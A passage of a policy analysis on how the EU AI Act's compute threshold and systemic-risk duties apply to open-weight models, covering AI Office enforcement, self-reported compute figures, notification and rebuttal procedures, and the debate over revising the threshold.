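Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. He infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties.

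Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that week that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor models in use. It had separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. She did not name the companies or mention training compute.

Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) instead reports that more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received requests focused on systemic risk. It dates Virkkunen's confirmation to 29 August, three days after Euractiv published its interview. Huxiu probably merged the two sets of requests, and Euractiv's version is safer to rely on because it comes from the interview itself.

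None of these accounts mentions an official challenge to a developer's compute figure, and no such challenge appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Commission keeps the information it receives confidential, so it could have questioned a figure privately.

### Who would do the checking

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer from Virkkunen reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that uses the new powers at 36 people. Forkast reports that the office is recruiting 40 contract staff, which would bring the total to about 165.

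The EU AI Office is hiring slowly. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, who says there are very few AI experts with European nationality. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer other European cities to Brussels. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

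These people also have to assess cyberattacks, loss of control and biological risks, so auditing compute figures is unlikely to be their main work. The Commission has said it will enforce the rules collaboratively and proportionately. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thinks it is hard to predict how the AI Office will use its powers.

### Whether self-reporting is good enough

One argument for the present system is that self-reporting is common in regulation. Companies calculate their own taxes and emissions, and authorities check a minority of the results and punish false ones. Falsifying a compute figure is also harder than it may seem, since engineers, finance staff and chip suppliers all know something about a large run and one of them could report it.

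The figure also doesn't have to be very accurate if the threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler argue it should be. An error of 10% then matters little, because a model at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is hardly less dangerous than one at 1.03 × 10^25. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission can still designate it.

Critics can reply that a tax authority has advantages the AI Office lacks. It usually deals with companies that have assets within its reach, and it can compare their returns with records from banks and employers. The three near-threshold models discussed above all come from Chinese companies, and the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no assets in the EU. It can order a provider to withdraw an open model, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

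Developers have an incentive to report a low figure, especially for open models, whose providers lose their exemption at the threshold. Because the regulator has so few staff and there is no public record of a compute audit, a developer may reasonably think a small understatement will go unnoticed. Tax economists look for this kind of behaviour by checking whether an unusual number of returns fall just below a threshold. There are still far too few open models near 10^25 FLOP for such a test, and a developer may have stayed just below the threshold legitimately by planning a slightly shorter run.

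Some developers have published figures that worked against them. Thinking Machines Lab released the numbers that put Inkling over the threshold, and Thomson Reuters reported a total that was probably much too high. But developers write technical reports mainly to show other researchers their work. As the legal consequences become more real, some may leave out the token count, which an exempt provider can lawfully do.

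Self-reporting works well enough for models far from the threshold. To bring Llama 3.1 405B below it, Meta would have had to claim fewer than 4.1 trillion training tokens instead of 15.6 trillion, and its own chip-hours would have contradicted the claim. The critics are right about models near the threshold, because a false figure could pass every check outsiders can make.

The AI Office's staff shortage is less of an obstacle here than in other parts of its work, because the unresolved cases in the table of open models above come from seven companies. These cases are the models near the threshold, those known only from outside estimates, and Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Mistral Large 4, whose published figures are incomplete. The Commission could ask each company for its token counts, chip-hours and cloud invoices by training stage, and a few specialists could compare the answers.

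## What follows when a model is above, near or below the line

A provider that expects its model to exceed 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. A provider below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, but it must track its model's total compute, and the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk. These procedures apply to few open models so far, because four of the five that appear to be above the threshold date from 2024, before the rules applied.

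### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will exceed the threshold, which can be long before the model does. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. By the simple formula, Inkling crossed the threshold about 90% of the way through its pre-training, and Llama 3.1 405B about a quarter of the way through. A provider that planned such a run and waited until the model crossed the threshold would notify too late.

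If the provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider for failing to notify. The systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, not from the Commission's decision, so the provider may already be in breach of them.

Some developers can exceed the threshold without having to submit a notification. The Act does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research, according to a European Commission FAQ. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says that development outside any commercial activity is also out of scope. A company that gives its weights away may still be covered, because a free release can be part of a commercial activity.

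### The duties once the weights are public

The systemic-risk duties suit a model that runs on its provider's servers better than one that anyone can download. The provider must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft.

Protecting a model's weights against theft matters mainly before the provider publishes them. After release, the provider still has to protect its servers and any unreleased versions. The Commission counts a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters, as an incident the provider must report.

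Reducing risk is harder for the provider of an open model than for the provider of a closed one, which can filter requests, suspend accounts and correct the model if something goes wrong. An open model's provider can publish a better version, but people can keep using the old one. It therefore has to find the main problems in advance and build its safeguards into the weights, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The European Commission wants thorough risk assessments before key decisions in a model's lifecycle. For an open model, the most important of these decisions is publishing the weights, because the provider can't reverse it.

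The assessment probably has to cover modifications that other people will make to the model. The Commission considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third line would change the risks, which is one reason the modifier takes on its own duties. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. These include fine-tuning that takes little compute and removes the model's safety training, so testing only the released version would not be enough.

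The Act requires a provider to track and report relevant information about incidents. The provider has no record of how people use downloaded copies of its model, so it has to rely on reports from users, researchers and the companies that host the model. A provider that offers no way to send such reports would find it hard to argue that it had tried to track incidents.

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures drafted by independent experts. A provider that doesn't sign the code must explain how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, and can expect more requests for information. Formal technical standards would offer more legal protection, because the Act presumes that a provider following them complies. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according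 to the European Parliament.

The provider of an open model that has just crossed the threshold is likely to face discussions before penalties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers and use its formal powers if those dialogues fail.

### Models from before August 2025

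Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This deadline applies to Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Grok-2 and Mistral Large 2, assuming their providers offered them in the EU at launch. Only outside estimates put Grok-2 and Mistral Large 2 above the threshold. Inkling, released in July 2026, is the only model of the five that has to comply now. Kimi K3 would also have to comply now if its undisclosed token count puts it over the threshold.

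The compliance deadline depends on when the provider first made the model available in the EU in any form, including through a chatbot or a paid interface. Publishing the weights later does not change the deadline. A company that launched a closed model in the EU in early 2025 and released its weights in 2026 would still have until August 2027 to comply.

The later compliance date also covers new versions that descend from the same pre-training run. The European Commission acknowledges that the transition may still apply to a "release" happening now, and that telling whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details. An outsider therefore can't always tell from a release date whether the provider has to comply yet.

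The extension probably doesn't pass to other companies. Moonshot AI appears to have until 2027 to comply for K2.5, but Cursor is a separate company and launched Composer 2, its modified version of K2.5, in March 2026. If Cursor is the provider of a new systemic-risk model, its duties already apply.

The European Commission does not expect providers of older models to retrain them or make them unlearn data where that is impossible. It also does not insist on training-data information that no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policies and data summaries.

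### Arguing that a model is not among the most advanced

A provider can include arguments against the classification with its notification. The usual argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it does not match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. It strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, such as:

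- the architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples
- how the provider selected and processed the data
- the training techniques
- the tools the model will use and the length of its context

It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore starts with a better case than one at 5 × 10^25.

Safety measures don't help a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still presents the risk and the safeguards only control it. Safeguards count instead toward the provider's duty to reduce risk. This rule makes particular sense for open models, because users can remove many of their safeguards.

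The duties continue while the Commission decides, and the guidelines set no deadline for its decision. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must give the provider a chance to respond to a draft decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider of an open model then also regains its exemption from documentation, as long as the model's licence qualifies. Any provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

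A provider that notified the European Commission before training, based only on forecasts, can add actual results when it has them. The Commission may consider them, and may set conditions in its decision for a later reassessment.

The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it expects this standard to rise. A provider planning a long training run therefore has to predict how its model will compare with competitors' models that don't exist yet. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds the uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law instead of resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain category.

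### Whether Llama 3.1 405B could succeed

Meta would have a good case that Llama 3.1 405B is not among the most advanced models, because it no longer matches open models trained with much less compute. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama's base version on most benchmarks in December 2024, five months after Llama's release and with less than a tenth of the training compute. V4-Flash is probably further ahead, since its base version does better than that of V3.2, V3's successor, on most benchmarks. Neither V3 nor V4-Flash comes near 10^25 FLOP.

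The main point against Meta is that its model's training compute is nearly four times the threshold. But the Commission uses compute as evidence of capability, and direct evidence of capability should outweigh it for a model that anyone can download and test.

Waiting also helps Meta, because the Commission would make its comparison when Meta notifies it. Meta does not have to comply until August 2027, when the model will be three years old. If the Commission accepted Meta's arguments before that deadline, the systemic-risk duties would never take effect for this model.

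Nemotron-4 340B has an even better case, because it is equally old and used less than half as much compute. Inkling is only about 10% above the threshold by the simple formula, but it is a recent model, and Thinking Machines Lab would have to show that it falls clearly short of the leading models of 2026.

### Near the threshold

A provider whose estimate is just below 10^25 FLOP must monitor its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. It must notify once it knows that further training will take the model past the threshold. For example, if Moonshot committed to enough further training to take K2.5 past the threshold, it would have to notify within two weeks of that decision, before most of the training had taken place.

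Once an exempt open model's total training compute crosses the threshold, its provider must also produce full technical documentation, including an account of training that may have ended a year earlier. The provider did not have to keep those records while the model was exempt, but saving the details at the time is much easier than reconstructing them later.

A provider that notifies unnecessarily may take on work it could have avoided, while one that wrongly fails to notify risks a fine and backdated duties. DeepSeek faces this decision with V4-Pro, whose published figures are too close to the threshold to show which side the model is on. DeepSeek has the exact numbers, so it has less excuse than an outsider for getting the answer wrong.

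Providers can also prepare without a formal notification. The Commission encourages them to contact it informally during training, and a provider below the threshold can sign the parts of the code of practice written for systemic-risk models.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include capability evaluations, the number of users, how well the model scales and its access to tools. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, so unlike a provider that failed to notify, it is not in breach for the period before that.

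The AI Office can apply the capability criterion to an open model by downloading the weights and running its own tests. Reach is harder to measure, because the provider may not know how many people use copies of its model on other companies' servers, and one download can serve a single hobbyist or a product with millions of customers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be an obvious candidate if the Commission decided that its compute was below the threshold. DeepSeek puts it three to six months behind the leading closed models of early 2026. Whether that makes it equivalent to the most advanced models depends on how large a gap the Commission allows, and the Commission has not published a number.

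No designation appears to be public as of early December 2026. The European Commission named no designated model when it announced the start of enforcement in August, and its scientific panel had first met only recently.

A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the request to give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. For an open model, the best reason is probably that newer models have overtaken it. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

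### Licences that exclude the EU

A developer can try to avoid all of this by keeping its model off the EU market, but other companies may build an open model into products they sell there. The European Commission then treats the model as on the EU market and the original developer as its provider, even if the developer supplied it only outside the EU.

The exception is a developer that has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use there, as well as building the model into systems meant for the EU. A licence that withholds permission only from people and companies based in the EU would probably not be enough, because a company elsewhere could still put the model into a product for European customers.

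If the exclusion is clear enough, the company that brings the model into the EU becomes the provider. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, that company would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks without access to the training records. It would probably also be breaking the licence.

A licence that forbids use in the EU is less certain to keep a model off the EU market if people there can still download the files. Making the files available in this way normally counts as placing the model on the market, and the Commission doesn't discuss cases where the licence forbids people in the EU to use the model. Blocking downloads from the EU as well would put the developer in a stronger position.

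A developer that uses an exclusion also loses its open-source exemption, because the Commission requires a qualifying licence to let anyone access and use the model. If the exclusion then proved ineffective, the developer would have to provide full documentation even for a model below 10^25 FLOP.

### The dispute over the threshold

Under Article 51, the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let a model reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise.

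Most political pressure has been to raise the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported combining a revised threshold with a rebuttal mechanism. Since providers can already contest the classification, these experts presumably wanted an easier or more clearly defined way to do so. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

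In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing the threshold.

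Raising the threshold to 10^26 would end the presumption of systemic risk for every open model in the table above. The disputes over Ling-2.5-1T, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 would matter much less, because no plausible token count would bring their pre-training near the new threshold. A model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach it, ten times what DeepSeek used.

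Providers with a qualifying licence would get their exemption back, and companies that modify these models would no longer inherit systemic-risk status. The EU's figure would also match California's and New York's, though the counting rules would still differ. Some closed models, such as Grok-3, would remain above the line. For open models, the Commission would have to rely entirely on designation, which it does not appear to have used.

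With a smaller increase, to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Inkling and Nemotron-4 340B would fall below the threshold, leaving Llama 3.1 405B as the only open model above it on its developer's own figures. The presumption would then, oddly, apply to a 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken, but not to Inkling. Any threshold between Inkling's total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 would create this mismatch.

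### Testing capability instead

The case for capability tests rests on results like DeepSeek-V3 doing better than Llama 3.1 405B, even though DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the threshold's compute and Llama used almost four times the threshold. Among open models, the threshold partly separates old, dense designs from new, sparse ones. With capability tests, regulators also wouldn't have to decide how to count synthetic data or the compute spent training a teacher model, because the tests measure what a model can do regardless of how it was trained.

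Open models suit this approach especially well. Outsiders can't see how many tokens a developer trained on, but they can run a test on the published weights and compare their results with the developer's. For closed models, they need the provider's cooperation, at least to test the model without safety filters.

The strongest objection to tests is that they can't be run until a model is at least partly trained. Testing an open model after release is too late to influence the decision to publish it. Forecasts from smaller models could help, but a provider would have an incentive to make them low.

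Developers usually want high test scores, but a provider trying to avoid regulation benefits from low ones and could get them by giving the model poor instructions or too little time. Outsiders can catch this if the model is open. The European Commission has noted that outside evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent.

The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model can leave the category because others have improved, even if it is still just as capable of helping with an attack. This relative test is defensible if people who want to misuse a model would choose a stronger one anyway, but harder to defend if the stronger models are closed and monitored and the older one is free to download.

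Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together. Compute could decide which providers must notify early and test their models, in line with Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter, and the test results could decide which of those providers take on the full duties. The compute threshold should not rise to 10^26, because it would miss the open models closest to the leading closed ones. A separate capability trigger could cover efficient models below the threshold. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, but LexisNexis lists the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission gave lower priority in 2026.
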